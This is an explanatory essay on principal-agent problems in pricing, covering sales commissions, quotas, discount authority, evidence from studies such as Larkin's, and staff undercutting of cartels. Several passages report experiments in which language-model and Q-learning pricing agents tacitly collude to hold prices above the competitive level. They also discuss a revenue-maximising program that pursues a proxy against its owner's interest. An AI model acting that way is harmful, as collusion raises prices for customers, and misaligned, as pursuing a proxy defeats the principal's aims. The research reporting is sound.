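# Principal-agent problems in pricing: do learning algorithms remove them or reproduce them?

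## What is a principal-agent problem, and who sets prices in a firm?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, leaves a decision to another, the agent, whose interests differ from the principal's and whose conduct the principal cannot fully check. Economists use the idea to study shareholders and managers, patients and doctors, and insurers and the people they insure. It applies to prices because, in most large firms, the people who bear the results of a price are not the people who quote it. Some firms now let software quote prices, which raises the same problem even though the software is not paid.

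Suppose a manufacturer's sales representative sells an industrial machine that costs $85,000 to build and lists at $100,000. The representative can discount it by up to 10% without approval and earns a commission of 2% of revenue. A customer offers to sign today at $90,000. If the representative holds out, the customer is equally likely to pay the list price next month or buy elsewhere. Signing today earns the representative $1,800, while waiting earns $1,000 on average. After commission, the owner makes $3,200 if the customer signs today and an average of $6,500 if the representative waits. The representative therefore gives a discount that the owner would refuse.

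The figures are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. Lo, Dessein and colleagues (2016), in *Price Delegation and Performance Pay*, surveyed 261 makers of industrial equipment and describe the same arrangement, in which representatives earn a commission proportional to revenue and can discount the list price by up to a set percentage without a manager's approval. That percentage is the representative's pricing authority. Agency slack is any gap between what the owner wants and what the representative does that results from their different interests.

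Why doesn't the owner simply forbid the discount? Mostly because the owner doesn't know the odds. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided principal-agent problems into two types. In a hidden-action problem the principal cannot see what the agent does, and cannot work it out from the result because luck also plays a part. The representative may have bargained for three weeks or folded in the first phone call, and the signed order looks the same. In a hidden-information problem the principal may well see the action, but not the observation behind it. The owner can read the discount off the invoice and still have no idea whether the customer really had another supplier lined up. (Textbooks often call the two types moral hazard and adverse selection. Arrow thought those terms, which come from insurance, fitted only special cases.)

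Different interests would do little harm if the owner could see everything. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2016 economics award explains, for example, that full insurance cover tempts people to be careless, but that this matters only because the insurer cannot observe every careless act.

The standard account of what all this costs comes from Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*. They define agency cost as a sum of three items:

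- Monitoring is what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent. Jensen and Meckling count budget limits, pay policies and operating rules here, so the 10% cap on discounts belongs under this heading.
- Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee good behaviour, or to guarantee compensation for bad.
- The residual loss is whatever the principal still loses through the agent's decisions after sensible spending on the first two.

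Sales departments have something close to bonding. MIT News' *Why let your sales force influence product prices?* describes research by Duncan Simester and Juanjuan Zhang, who found firms that require sales staff to produce evidence, such as proof that the client is considering a rival's product, before approving a lower price. The time spent collecting this evidence is a cost of making the salesperson's claims believable. The residual loss in the example is $3,300, the difference between the owner's two figures, if no cheaper safeguard exists. An owner who sat in on every negotiation could recover that money but might well spend more than $3,300 doing so. A well-run firm can therefore still have some agency slack.

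### Why owners let other people set prices

An owner who set every price would avoid the agency problem but could not use what lower-level staff know about demand. In the model in *Cost Coordination* (Harrington 2022), a senior executive knows what the product costs, and a pricing manager or sales representative knows how strong demand is in each market. Harrington assumes that both care about the firm's profit, so they have no conflict of interest. The executive still delegates pricing, because a price set at the top cannot vary with information that only the lower level has. When interests do conflict, the firm tolerates some agency slack in order to use that information.

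*The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion* estimates how much this information was worth to a car-loan lender that let local salespeople adjust its listed prices. Their adjustments raised profit by about 11% on average. The study also calculated that a central, data-driven pricing system could have added up to 20% to the profit the lender actually made. The second figure comes from a simulation, so it deserves less weight than the first, but it fairly represents the commercial case for pricing software, which is that prices can respond to the customer without a salesperson making the decision.

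Most firms delegate some pricing authority but not all of it. Lo and colleagues found that firms gave more authority to sales representatives with longer tenure and greater skill. They gave less where industry demand fluctuated or technology changed quickly, since head office probably knows more than someone in the field under those conditions. Firms set a price floor because representatives paid a commission on revenue tend to price too low.

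In *Pricing in firm-to-firm trade*, Macedoni and Mattana (2024) studied a firm that reduced its sales agents' control over prices. Viking, a Danish multinational that sells life-saving equipment to ships and offshore platforms, had let its agents set the prices of the products studied. In March 2018 it issued lists of recommended and minimum prices, and agents who went below the minimum had to justify it to a superior. Prices then moved up or down towards the recommended level.

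The usual chain of command runs from the owners to senior executives, who set profit targets and know costs. Below them are pricing or product managers, who draw up list prices and discount limits, and then the salespeople who deal with customers. Everyone in the middle is an agent to the level above and a principal to the level below. Jensen and Meckling noted that agency costs arise at every level, though they analysed only the top one, partly because the contracts lower down are more varied and less explicit. Pricing causes friction at these lower levels. In Simester and Zhang's survey, about 72% of executives agreed that salespeople want prices that are too low. Salespeople reply that product managers are unrealistic, according to Simester, quoted by MIT News.

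Pricing in real firms is often less orderly than a chain. Thrane, Jarmatz and colleagues interviewed and shadowed staff at two firms and found that pricing was a collective process involving people from across the organisation. Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2024), in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, had access to a large US airline's internal data and models, and concluded that a single rational decision-maker is a poor description of how the airline prices. Three departments (network planning, pricing and revenue management) each feed their own inputs into a shared formula, so nobody there sets the fare the way a shopkeeper sets the price of a loaf. The airline's case also shows that software can be central to pricing while people still carry out separate tasks around it.

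### Three kinds of pricing software

The simplest pricing software follows fixed rules. A person writes an instruction such as "match the cheapest rival, but never go below cost plus 10%", and the program carries it out, perhaps thousands of times a day. The program doesn't learn, so it keeps applying a bad rule until somebody rewrites it.

A reinforcement learner starts with no such rule. It develops one by trying different prices, recording the profit that follows, and shifting towards prices that have earned high profits. Q-learning, the version economists have studied most in this setting, keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each possible price in each situation, which might be defined by the prices all the firms charged last time. The designer decides what counts as a reward and how much weight to give later rewards.

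Language-model agents are the newest kind. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, receives instructions and market data as text and answers with a price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a typical experimental version. The agent gets a fixed prompt with instructions to maximise long-run cumulative profit, along with the number of firms, its cost and the permitted price range. Every period it also gets a table of all the firms' prices and its own sales and profit over the last 20 periods. It answers with a price and two notes of up to 40 words each, one on its plan for the coming round and one on any lesson from the results so far. These notes are its only memory beyond the table.

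The firm steers a language-model agent mainly through the wording of the prompt. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) treats the agent's policy as fixed once it is in use, so the same prompt and history lead to the same behaviour. The price still changes from period to period because the history changes. In this looser sense the agent learns too, although the model itself does not change.

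### Competition, collusion and patience

Suppose two similar hotels face each other across a street. The competitive price, which economists call the one-shot Nash price, is the one at which neither hotel can gain by changing its own rate for a single night, given what the other charges. It is usually a little above cost because some guests prefer one hotel to the other. The monopoly price is higher and would maximize the hotels' combined profit. At that price, either hotel could earn more tonight by undercutting the other, which means lowering its rate slightly to take some of the other's guests. "Undercutting" also describes an employee selling below the price the firm's leadership wants.

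Firms collude when they keep prices above the competitive level because each expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them. Collusion is explicit if the firms have agreed on it. Leslie (2008), in *Cartels, Agency Costs, and Finding Virtue in Faithless Agents*, recounts how the auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's both announced non-negotiable commission rates for sellers in 1995. Notes that Christie's later gave the authorities showed that the two chief executives had been meeting in secret, and Sotheby's pleaded guilty to price fixing. Collusion is tacit if the same expectation of reward and punishment keeps prices up without an agreement. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) traces this explanation from 1960s economic theory to recent experiments with Q-learning and language-model agents.

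Whether the threat of retaliation works depends on how much the decision-maker cares about later profit. Economists express this with a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. At 0.95, a dollar of profit next period counts for 95 cents today, and a dollar the period after counts for about 90. At 0, only present profit counts. Researchers can set an algorithm's discount factor directly. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model agents with a factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of $1.80, while two that had been made short-sighted settled at about $1.47, roughly the competitive price. An employee's discount factor can't be set this way, but someone who expects to change jobs soon may behave as if it were low.

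### What changes when the agent is an algorithm

Replacing a salesperson with an algorithm can leave the agency problem in place. An algorithm has no salary, career or quota, but it still acts on an objective that somebody chose. Suppose the machine maker replaces its representative with a program that maximises revenue over the current week. Signing at $90,000 brings in $90,000 this week and holding out for a higher price brings in nothing, so the program gives the same discount as the representative did. The owner cares about long-run profit, but the program maximises weekly revenue, which is only a convenient, measurable proxy for it.

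Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, describe two steps in getting an AI agent to act for its principal: finding out what the principal wants and making sure the agent honours it. Economists studying the principal-agent problem take the first step as done and focus on a self-interested agent that shirks. With AI agents the first step is itself hard, because nobody can write instructions that cover every case. It may also be unclear who the principal is. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims can shape an agent that supposedly works for its user.

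When a firm moves pricing authority from an employee to a learning algorithm, does the price come closer to the one that would serve the owners' long-run profit, or does the gap between the two prices remain for a different reason?

The answer will not settle whether the change is good, because owners, employees and customers can fare differently. In the opening example, the discount costs the owner $3,300 in expected profit, gains the representative $800, and gets the customer a machine for $10,000 less than list. Calling this a "problem" means judging it from the owner's point of view. Leslie argues that in a cartel, where the executives are the principals and the managers and salespeople who carry out the price fixing are their agents, an agent who betrays the principal does the public a service. The airline case involves no crime, but there too the divided process produced higher welfare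 than the fares a single rational decision-maker would have charged, according to simulations by Hortaçsu and colleagues.

Harrington models the reverse case, in which every employee is loyal and customers lose. Executives at rival firms secretly agree to give their own sales staff an inflated cost figure. The staff, unaware of the agreement, price competitively based on that figure, so prices rise at all the firms. Harrington thinks real cartels have worked in much this way, including one in which senior managers of European truck makers met from 1997 to 2004 to discuss, and sometimes agree on, increases in their list prices.

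## Why do short-term incentives lead employees to cut prices?

Even without a cartel to undermine, salespeople can have reason to discount too much, as the machine maker's representative did. Changing the basis of the commission can remove that reason. Suppose a product costs $60 to make, and the salesperson closes the sale 50% of the time at a price of $100 and 70% of the time at $80.

| Price | Chance of sale | Expected revenue | Expected profit before commission | Commission at 5% of revenue | Commission at 10% of margin |
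|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | $50 | $20 | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| $80 | 70% | $56 | $14 | $2.80 | $1.40 |

Before commission, the firm makes $6 more per customer by charging $100 than by offering $80. A salesperson who earns 5% of revenue makes 30 cents more per customer by offering $80. If the firm instead pays 10% of the margin (the price minus the $60 cost), the salesperson also earns more at $100, so the firm doesn't need to forbid the discount.

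Revenue is a poor proxy here because it leaves out the $60 that each sale costs the firm. A discount makes a sale more likely, but that cost never affects the salesperson's pay. According to the literature review in *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, Weinberg showed in 1975 that salespeople who set their own prices and earn a commission on gross margin will maximise the company's profit along with their own income.

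A commission on margin can still encourage discounting if a lower price saves the salesperson work. Suppose the 50% chance of a sale at $100 depends on a product demonstration, and the salesperson values the effort of giving it at 80 cents. The $80 price needs no demonstration. With a commission of 10% of margin, holding out for $100 is now worth $1.20 to the salesperson and discounting is worth $1.40. The firm would have to pay a little over 13% of margin to make the demonstration worth the salesperson's effort. Joseph (2001) modelled this temptation to cut the price instead of working to make the sale, and concluded that head office should sometimes take pricing away from the sales force.

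Selling costs can also push prices up. *Upstream conduct and price authority with competing organizations* (Andreu, Neven and colleagues, 2023) models sales agents who pay distribution costs that the firm can't verify. These agents set prices too high because they hope to pass the costs on to customers, so the firm imposes a maximum price. Whether delegation leads to undercutting therefore depends on which costs and revenues the agent shares in.

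### Quotas and deadlines

Suppose the firm keeps the 10% margin commission and adds a $20 bonus for anyone who makes ten sales by 31 March. On the last afternoon, a salesperson has nine sales and one customer left. At $100, the expected pay is 0.5 × ($4 + $20), or $12. At $80, it is 0.7 × ($2 + $20), or $15.40. The discount now pays better, as it would with any bonus above $3, because the bonus doesn't depend on the price.

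A colleague with eight sales and one customer left can't reach the bonus, and another with ten sales already has it, so both will hold out for $100. The value of one more sale to the salesperson therefore depends on how the quarter has gone so far, rather than on its value to the firm.

Deadlines also affect when people sell. A customer who would have paid $100 in April may agree to buy in March for $80, in which case the firm has given away $20 for a sale it was going to make anyway. Salespeople who have no hope of the March bonus have the opposite motive, to hold orders back until April. (The trade calls this sandbagging.)

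Many firms also raise the commission rate as sales accumulate. Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, describes the usual arrangement in enterprise software (the large systems that companies buy to run their operations). Salespeople earn a fairly low percentage until they reach their quota, then a higher one, then much higher ones beyond that. Suppose the rate is 5% on the first $300,000 of sales in a quarter and 10% on everything above it. A salesperson who closes four $200,000 deals, one per quarter, earns $40,000 over the year. If all four close in the same quarter, the salesperson earns $65,000. The extra $25,000 is a good reason to offer customers a discount to sign in that quarter.

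A flat commission avoids this because it pays the same rate whenever a sale happens. The economist Lizi Yu and a co-author note that most firms still pay salespeople threshold bonuses, even though the advantages of flat commissions are well known.

### How much does this cost?

If quotas matter across the economy, sales should jump at the end of each firm's fiscal year, whichever month that is. *Fiscal year ends and nonlinear incentive contracts* (Oyer, 1998) tests this with US data from 1985 to 1992. Firms' fiscal years end in different months, so the paper can separate fiscal-year effects from seasonal ones such as Christmas. Manufacturers sold more at the end of their fiscal year, and less at the start, than in the middle.

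*The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality* (Oyer, 1995), a working paper, reported that average prices were substantially lower towards the end of the fiscal year in many industries. These price changes were small enough that they explained only part of the seasonal pattern in sales. Oyer's explanation was that all salespeople can work harder before a deadline, while only some can influence when their customers buy.

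Data on whole firms can't show whether sales rise at year-end because employees work harder, shift orders from one period to another, or cut prices. Steenburgh (2008), in *Effort or Timing*, studied individual salespeople and found that lump-sum bonuses mainly made them work harder, and that they shifted few orders between periods. A year-end jump in sales is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that employees cut prices.

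The best evidence that short-term incentives sometimes lead employees to cut prices comes from a single company. In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, Larkin (2014) studied close to 8,000 deals made by 412 salespeople over seven years at a leading enterprise software vendor with an accelerating commission plan. The average deal was around $350,000, and the average discount was over 30%. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it one quarter earlier or later, then estimated how much larger discounts were when the closing date favoured the salesperson.

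Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they earned more for closing the deal. Larkin estimated that this cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue, or roughly $23 million to $31 million a year across about 1,100 deals. Larkin also tested whether the vendor was deliberately offering low prices at quarter-end to buyers patient enough to wait for them, and found that this didn't account for the result.

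The 6–8% figure covers only the cost of mispricing. A flat commission would not necessarily have left the vendor 6–8% better off, because the vendor's plan may also have made people work harder. Larkin also suggests, as Kwak reports, that accelerating plans may attract overconfident salespeople, who put in more work than their real chance of reaching the top rates justifies.

It is also not certain whose incentives caused the discounts. A reader with 25 years in enterprise software commented on Kwak's article that salespeople could rarely give a 30% discount without permission from above. In this reader's experience, the main pressure came from executives trying to meet quarterly targets. This is one person's account of five companies, but managers who approve discounts are also agents.

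In *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, Benson (2013) found systematic evidence of gaming by sales managers, though over staffing instead of prices. The study used pay data from 244 firms. Managers who were close to their own quotas had a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and lower those salespeople's targets. This motive explained an estimated 13–15% of the decisions to retain poor performers or adjust their quotas. If a firm sends every large discount to a manager for approval, that manager may face the same deadline as the salesperson.

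### Should sales staff have pricing authority at all?

In the earliest well-known study of salespeople's pricing authority, Stephenson, Cron and Frazier (1979) compared 108 suppliers of medical equipment. The firms that gave their sales staff the most authority had the lowest sales and profits, as one might expect if salespeople cut prices so readily. Of the firms surveyed, 23% allowed unlimited discretion, 48% allowed it within limits, and 29% fixed their prices centrally.

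Later studies found more favorable results for delegation. Frenzen and colleagues (2010) surveyed 181 German firms in industrial machinery and electrical engineering and found that delegating pricing to salespeople was associated with better performance, especially where markets were uncertain and the salesperson knew things head office didn't. Homburg and colleagues (2012) surveyed 124 German firms that sell to other businesses and found that profitability was highest with a moderate amount of delegation and lower at either extreme.

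All three studies compare different firms, so none can establish that delegation caused the results. A company with a weak product, for example, might let its salespeople discount freely because it is already struggling. The comparisons also don't separate two effects of pricing authority. It lets salespeople use their local knowledge, but it also lets them put their own interests ahead of the firm's. The relative size of these effects will depend on the pay plan, the product and how good head office's prices would have been.

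The car-loan study by Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin, discussed earlier, separates these effects better because its data come from a single lender. It covers about 2.1 million approved loans, 69% of which borrowers took up. Car dealership employees adjusted the interest rate, and the dealership usually kept the difference between the rate the lender asked for and the rate the borrower agreed to.

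A dealer who senses that a borrower will sign anyway charges more, so in the raw data high rates go with willing borrowers, and people look less sensitive to price than they are. To estimate how borrowers would have responded to other rates, Phillips and colleagues predicted the rate each borrower would have received without the dealer's judgement, partly from the rates on similar loans in other regions that month. They treated the gap between the actual and predicted rate as the dealer's adjustment. With this correction, they estimated that a 1% increase in the interest rate reduced take-up among the safest borrowers by 1.10%, compared with 0.38% without it.

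The gap might reflect factors other than the dealer's judgement. As a check, the study applied the same method to an online lender that set every rate centrally, and there the gap did not predict who would accept a loan. This supports interpreting the gap as the dealer's judgement, although the online data came from a different period.

Dealers raised rates for the safest borrowers by about 14% on average and cut them for the riskiest by about 6%. The increases were profitable for the lender, but it would have made about 2% more on the riskiest loans by keeping its own rates. One explanation in the study is that dealers did not directly bear the risk of default, so they reversed the increases headquarters had added to cover that risk. If so, dealers were using local knowledge with safe borrowers but creating agency slack with risky ones.

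Better central prices made most of the dealers' knowledge unnecessary. Once the researchers replaced the lender's rates with optimised ones, the dealers' adjustments raised profit by less than one further percentage point. Phillips told Columbia Business School that local negotiation adds a lot when a firm's starting prices are not very good, and much less when the firm has set them well from data. But central control does not guarantee good prices. The online lender charged an average of 6.2% when the estimated optimum was 4.9%, and the better rates would have raised its profit by 38%.

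These simulations hold fixed the dealers' influence over which lender a customer chooses. Jiang, Wei and colleagues studied several banks that stopped dealers from marking up loans and paid them a fixed percentage of the loan amount instead. Interest rates fell for borrowers with poor credit and rose for those with good credit. Yet the banks lost poor-credit customers and gained good-credit ones, the opposite of what one would expect from the rate changes. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the dealers' influence over borrowers, which a bank must still account for after it ends markups.

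Dealers probably benefit from borrowers' inattention to finance charges. Low, Lanning and colleagues (2020), in *Auto Dealer Loan Intermediation*, found that many car buyers respond much less to finance charges than to the price of the vehicle. Borrowers pay for a loan markup that benefits the dealer and sometimes the lender.

Incentives do not fully explain how people set prices. Some employees barely use new pricing authority. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a field experiment at a pharmacy chain in which local managers began changing prices only after two months, and then tended to raise the prices of expensive drugs.

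### Paying an employee to learn about the customer

Finding out what a customer would pay takes time and questions, and a salesperson who can sell at a safe low price may not bother. The examples so far have left out this effort. *Price Delegation with Learning Agents* (Atasu, Ciocan and Désir, 2024) models it formally. The agent chooses whether to spend effort learning the customer's valuation, the most that customer would pay, and then quotes a price. The firm has to design a contract that encourages both the effort and a sensible price.

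In a simple hypothetical case, customers' valuations range evenly from $0 to $100, the product costs nothing to supply, and learning one customer's valuation takes the salesperson $2 worth of effort. Without that knowledge, the best price is $50, which half of customers accept, for average revenue of $25. A salesperson who knows each customer's valuation can charge exactly that and bring in $50 on average. The firm therefore wants the salesperson to make the effort, but with a flat commission it must offer at least 8%, which costs an average of $4 per customer.

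The firm can pay less by offering a commission that rises faster than the price. Suppose the salesperson earns $0.87 ÷ (1 − *p*/100) for a sale at price *p*, capped at the payment for a $90 sale. A sale at $50 then pays $1.74, and one at $90 or more pays about $8.70. A salesperson who guesses at a price makes the sale with probability 1 − *p*/100, which cancels the denominator, so guessing earns 87 cents on average at any price up to $90. An informed salesperson never loses a sale and earns $2.87 on average, just enough to cover the $2 of effort and match the 87 cents from guessing. The firm therefore pays an average of $2.87 instead of $4. Raising the cap brings the average payment closer to $2, the least that could compensate for the effort.

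*Price Delegation with Learning Agents* recommends, under reasonable assumptions, a commission that is convex in revenue (it rises at an increasing rate) up to a cap. Such contracts can bring the firm as close as it likes to what it would earn if it could dictate both the effort and the price, even though the agent never has to pay the firm anything. The result also extends to a firm with several customers and limited stock.

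A convex commission can encourage either higher prices or price cuts, depending on what determines the commission rate. In the one-customer case, a salesperson can reach a higher rate only by charging a higher price. At Larkin's software vendor, which also had a convex commission, the rate depended on cumulative sales, so a salesperson could reach a higher rate by cutting prices to bring in more deals before the quarter ended.

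### What the pay plan doesn't measure

Both the margin commission and the learning contract reward the result of the current sale, but an employer usually also wants other things, such as customers who don't expect a discount next time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) showed why rewarding only the measurable part of a job can be worse than offering no performance pay.

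In Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, an agent divides effort between tasks. If the tasks compete for the same hours, the agent will work on both only if an extra hour brings the same personal reward in each. When a firm measures this quarter's sales but not the care a salesperson takes to protect future prices, any commission on sales makes an hour of selling worth more to the salesperson than an hour of care, so effort shifts to selling. If the firm can't do without that care, the best commission is zero. This result depends on people on a plain salary doing a reasonable amount of both tasks, which is plausible for many jobs but not for all.

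In pricing, a stronger incentive to sell can therefore leave the firm worse off even if sales rise. The reader who commented on Kwak's article said that, over 30 years, enterprise software companies had taught their customers to wait for the end of the quarter or year and ask for a bigger discount. This benefited the customers who learned to wait, but no single quarter's commission statement shows the companies' long-run loss.

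### What the remedies cost

A margin commission is the most direct correction when salespeople ignore costs. The firm needs a believable cost figure for each deal and must let salespeople see it, or at least infer it from their pay. As the earlier examples showed, the commission does not solve the effort or quota problems.

Discount limits reduce the damage but don't change the salesperson's motive to cut prices. In the earlier example of a product that costs $60, suppose the firm forbids any price below $90, at which 60% of customers buy. A salesperson on a revenue commission will charge exactly $90, which brings in expected revenue of $54 and an expected profit of $18 instead of $14. But if a customer would certainly pay $80 and no more, the limit loses the firm a $20 profit that a trusted employee could have secured.

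In theory, a company can set prices centrally and still use what its salespeople know. Mishra and Prasad (2004) showed that if a salesperson learns about the customer before signing the contract, a suitable pay formula can induce them to reveal what they know, and head office can get the full benefit of delegation. The drawback, according to Phillips and colleagues, is that the formula may be a complicated function of both quantity and price.

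Deferred pay addresses the time problem by making part of the commission depend on later results, such as whether the customer renews at a decent price. It is expensive if the salesperson is impatient or expects to leave. Someone who values a dollar next year at 70 cents today needs a promise of about $1.43 next year to give up a dollar now. If the firm values next year's dollar at 95 cents, that promise costs it about $1.36 in today's money. Later results also depend more on luck and on other people's work, so the pay becomes riskier for the employee.

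Firms can also drop the quota. Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair modeled one company's sales force, estimated how much gaming cost the company, and helped managers design a pay plan without quotas, which began in 2009. Revenue rose by 9%, or about $1 million a month, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011). The new plan was also extremely popular with the sales staff. Kwak had guessed that experienced salespeople would suspect any new plan of being a pay cut, causing discord and resignations that would outweigh the gain.

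Capping commissions is less promising. In *One Size Does Not Fit All When Motivating a Sales Force* (Darden School of Business), Steenburgh warns that star salespeople stop selling once they reach the cap, and recommends higher rates for sales beyond the target. But Larkin's salespeople exploited such higher rates. Steenburgh's advice is probably safe for a firm whose staff can't alter prices or delivery dates, but riskier for one that lets them negotiate both.

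With a clawback, an employer takes back pay when a result disappoints. In the most familiar kind, the salesperson returns the commission if the customer cancels or never pays. This discourages bad deals, but the salesperson can lose pay because of events beyond their control. In another kind, the employer pays the bonus in advance and reclaims it if the salesperson misses the target. Behavioural economists had expected this to increase effort, because people dislike losing money they already have.

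Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2024), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, tested prepaid bonuses at 294 car dealerships, randomly assigning $66 million in bonuses to be paid before or after the sales period. The targets and amounts were the same. Prepayment reduced sales by an estimated 5% and cost $45 million in revenue over four months, which the researchers attribute to stronger incentives for gaming. The carmaker, which has more than 1,000 dealers, had believed the scheme would motivate them. The researchers recommended a trial first, according to Olin Business School's *Research reveals claw-back bonus schemes can lead to big losses* (2024).

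## When does an employee's price-cutting undermine high prices between competitors?

When a few rivals all charge high prices, a needless discount can cost a firm far more than its margin on one sale, because the rivals may respond by cutting their own prices. The employee who sets the price may bear little of that later loss.

### How patient a firm has to be

Suppose two rival firms both charge a high price and each earns a profit of $10 million per period. If one undercuts the other, it earns $18 million for one period, until the other reacts. From then on both charge the competitive price, and each earns $6 million per period.

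Write δ for the discount factor. Holding the high price forever is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 18 now plus 6 in every later period, or 18 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Holding is at least as good as undercutting when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 18 − 12δ, so δ must be at least 8/12, or about 0.667. With any other profits, the same steps give

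δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) ÷ (deviation profit − competitive profit)

where the deviation profit is what a firm earns while it undercuts. The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from undercutting. The bottom is the fall in profit when retaliation begins.

A firm with a discount factor of 0.95 is well above the threshold. Holding the price is worth $200 million to it, compared with $132 million for undercutting.

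The calculation assumes that profits stay the same from period to period, that the rival always notices a price cut after one period, and that retaliation never ends. Milder retaliation would raise the threshold. The firms must also expect to go on competing indefinitely. If both knew which period was the last, neither would keep the price high in that period, so neither would have a reason to keep it high in the one before, and so on back to the start. A discount factor above the threshold makes the high price sustainable but doesn't guarantee it, so two patient firms may still undercut each other.

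Igami and Sugaya (2017), in *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, applied a version of this condition to four vitamin cartels of the 1990s. The members compared sales records every quarter and checked them against government statistics, so in the model a cheating firm earns extra profit for three months before the others retaliate. With monthly periods, this delay means that δ³ has to reach the threshold instead of δ. In the example above, the monthly discount factor would have to be at least about 0.874.

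Igami and Sugaya estimated each firm's profits from court documents and found that the incentive to collude had fallen sharply for Roche, the leading producer, by the time the vitamin C cartel collapsed in 1995. Chinese exports had been growing, and demand had grown less than it might have. In the other three markets, the incentive to collude was more than strong enough to sustain the cartels, which lasted until the US government prosecuted them in 1999. The model explains all four outcomes without any disloyal employees, so a cartel's collapse is not in itself a sign that sales staff undercut it.

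### An employee's shorter horizon

Suppose one of the firms lets a sales manager set its price. The manager earns 1% of each period's profit and has a 65% chance of still having the job next period. Like the firm, the manager values a dollar next period at 95 cents today, but will receive it only if still employed. The manager's effective discount factor is therefore 0.65 × 0.95 = 0.6175, which is below the threshold.

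| Who decides | Discount factor | Value of holding the price | Value of undercutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 0.95 | 200 | 132 |
| The manager (before taking 1%) | 0.6175 | 26.1 | 27.7 |

The manager gains about $15,000 by undercutting, which is 1% of the difference, while the firm loses $68 million in long-run value. A 2% share would double the manager's gain but wouldn't change the decision, because it would double the payoffs from both undercutting and holding the price. To make the manager hold the price, the firm would have to raise the manager's chance of staying to just over 70%.

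This version also assumes that the manager knows the rival will retaliate, faces no punishment for undercutting, is no more likely to leave after doing so, and gets nothing from the firm after leaving.

The length of a period, meaning the time a rival takes to react to a price cut, also matters a great deal. A 35% chance of leaving within a year is believable in a sales job, but a rival that took a year to notice a price cut would be very slow. If the rival reacts within three months, the same manager has an effective discount factor of about 0.89 per quarter and keeps the price high. Job turnover alone is therefore a weak explanation for undercutting unless rivals retaliate slowly.

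Pay based on revenue gives a manager a stronger reason to undercut. Suppose the product costs $2 a unit. Each firm sells 10 million units when both charge $3 or both charge the competitive price of $2.60, and a firm that undercuts at $2.90 sells 20 million. The profits are the same as before, but the revenues are $30 million, $26 million and $58 million. For a manager paid on revenue, the discount factor needed to hold the high price rises to (58 − 30)/(58 − 26), or 0.875. A manager with a 90% chance of staying each period has an effective discount factor of 0.855, and so undercuts if paid on revenue but holds the price if paid on profit.

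A salesperson may not consider whether competitors will retaliate. In a sales force of 50, one person's discount probably won't start a price war, and if it does, the other 49 will bear most of the cost. A salesperson who doesn't know that the firm is colluding has no particular reason to expect retaliation, so even a very patient one would cut the price to earn the commission.

### Do sales staff really undercut cartels?

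The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), set out the agency-slack argument in *Pricing algorithms* (2018), following an article by the legal scholar Salil Mehra. Senior managers agree with their rivals on a high price, but salespeople and other staff may have reasons to undercut it. Some prefer an immediate payoff to the cartel's long-term benefits, while others are competing with colleagues for promotion or sales-linked pay. The CMA suggested that pricing software could reduce this slack and so make a cartel more stable.

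The argument is plausible, but the CMA's account gives no examples of cartels that staff undermined in this way. Examples have to come from case records. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) uses European Commission decisions from 2000–2004 to study about 20 cartels, and briefly discusses "over-zealous sales representatives".

The clearest case is the cartel in lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed. Two executives of Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American agribusiness, told the other members that sales representatives tended to take the buyer's side and cut prices. They said that ADM's best salesman had given a customer a price of only $1.13 the previous week, and that ADM had fired him. Harrington takes this from James Lieber's book about the case. The executives might well have wanted to explain a low ADM price to their fellow conspirators, and blaming a salesman would have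 been convenient even if the story was false.

The other cases are weaker evidence. In the industrial gases cartel, the Commission found several offers below the agreed terms and thought some might be retaliation and others the work of over-zealous salesmen. At Sotheby's, staff complained about the fixed commissions that their chief executive had secretly agreed with Christie's. The Amsterdam office feared losing business to other auction houses and proposed adapting the rates, but headquarters refused. This shows that employees wanted to compete on price, but not that they did.

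Harrington's study therefore provides only thin evidence of employees undercutting cartels, consisting of one fairly specific report and some suspicions and complaints. This evidence may understate the problem, since a regulator has to prove that firms agreed on prices and has less reason to find out who quoted a particular low price. But Harrington also warns that cartels the authorities discover may be less effective than those they don't, which could make the problem look more common than it is.

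Larkin's study of the software vendor is much better evidence that salespeople will cut prices at their employer's expense. But it concerns one firm's pay plan, and nothing in it suggests that the vendor was colluding. The claim that salespeople destabilise cartels is an inference from that evidence. How often they do so, or how much sooner cartels end as a result, is unknown.

### How cartels controlled their sales staff

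There is better evidence that executives worried about their sales staff, because they took precautions that had a drawback. ADM moved pricing decisions to the highest level of the company and urged the other lysine producers to do the same. Doing so meant giving up whatever the sales staff knew about individual customers.

Firing the salesman was also a kind of precaution. If undercutting would get the manager in the earlier example fired, it is worth only 18, while holding the price is still worth 26.1. A believable threat of dismissal is therefore enough to stop this manager from undercutting, provided the firm notices the price cut.

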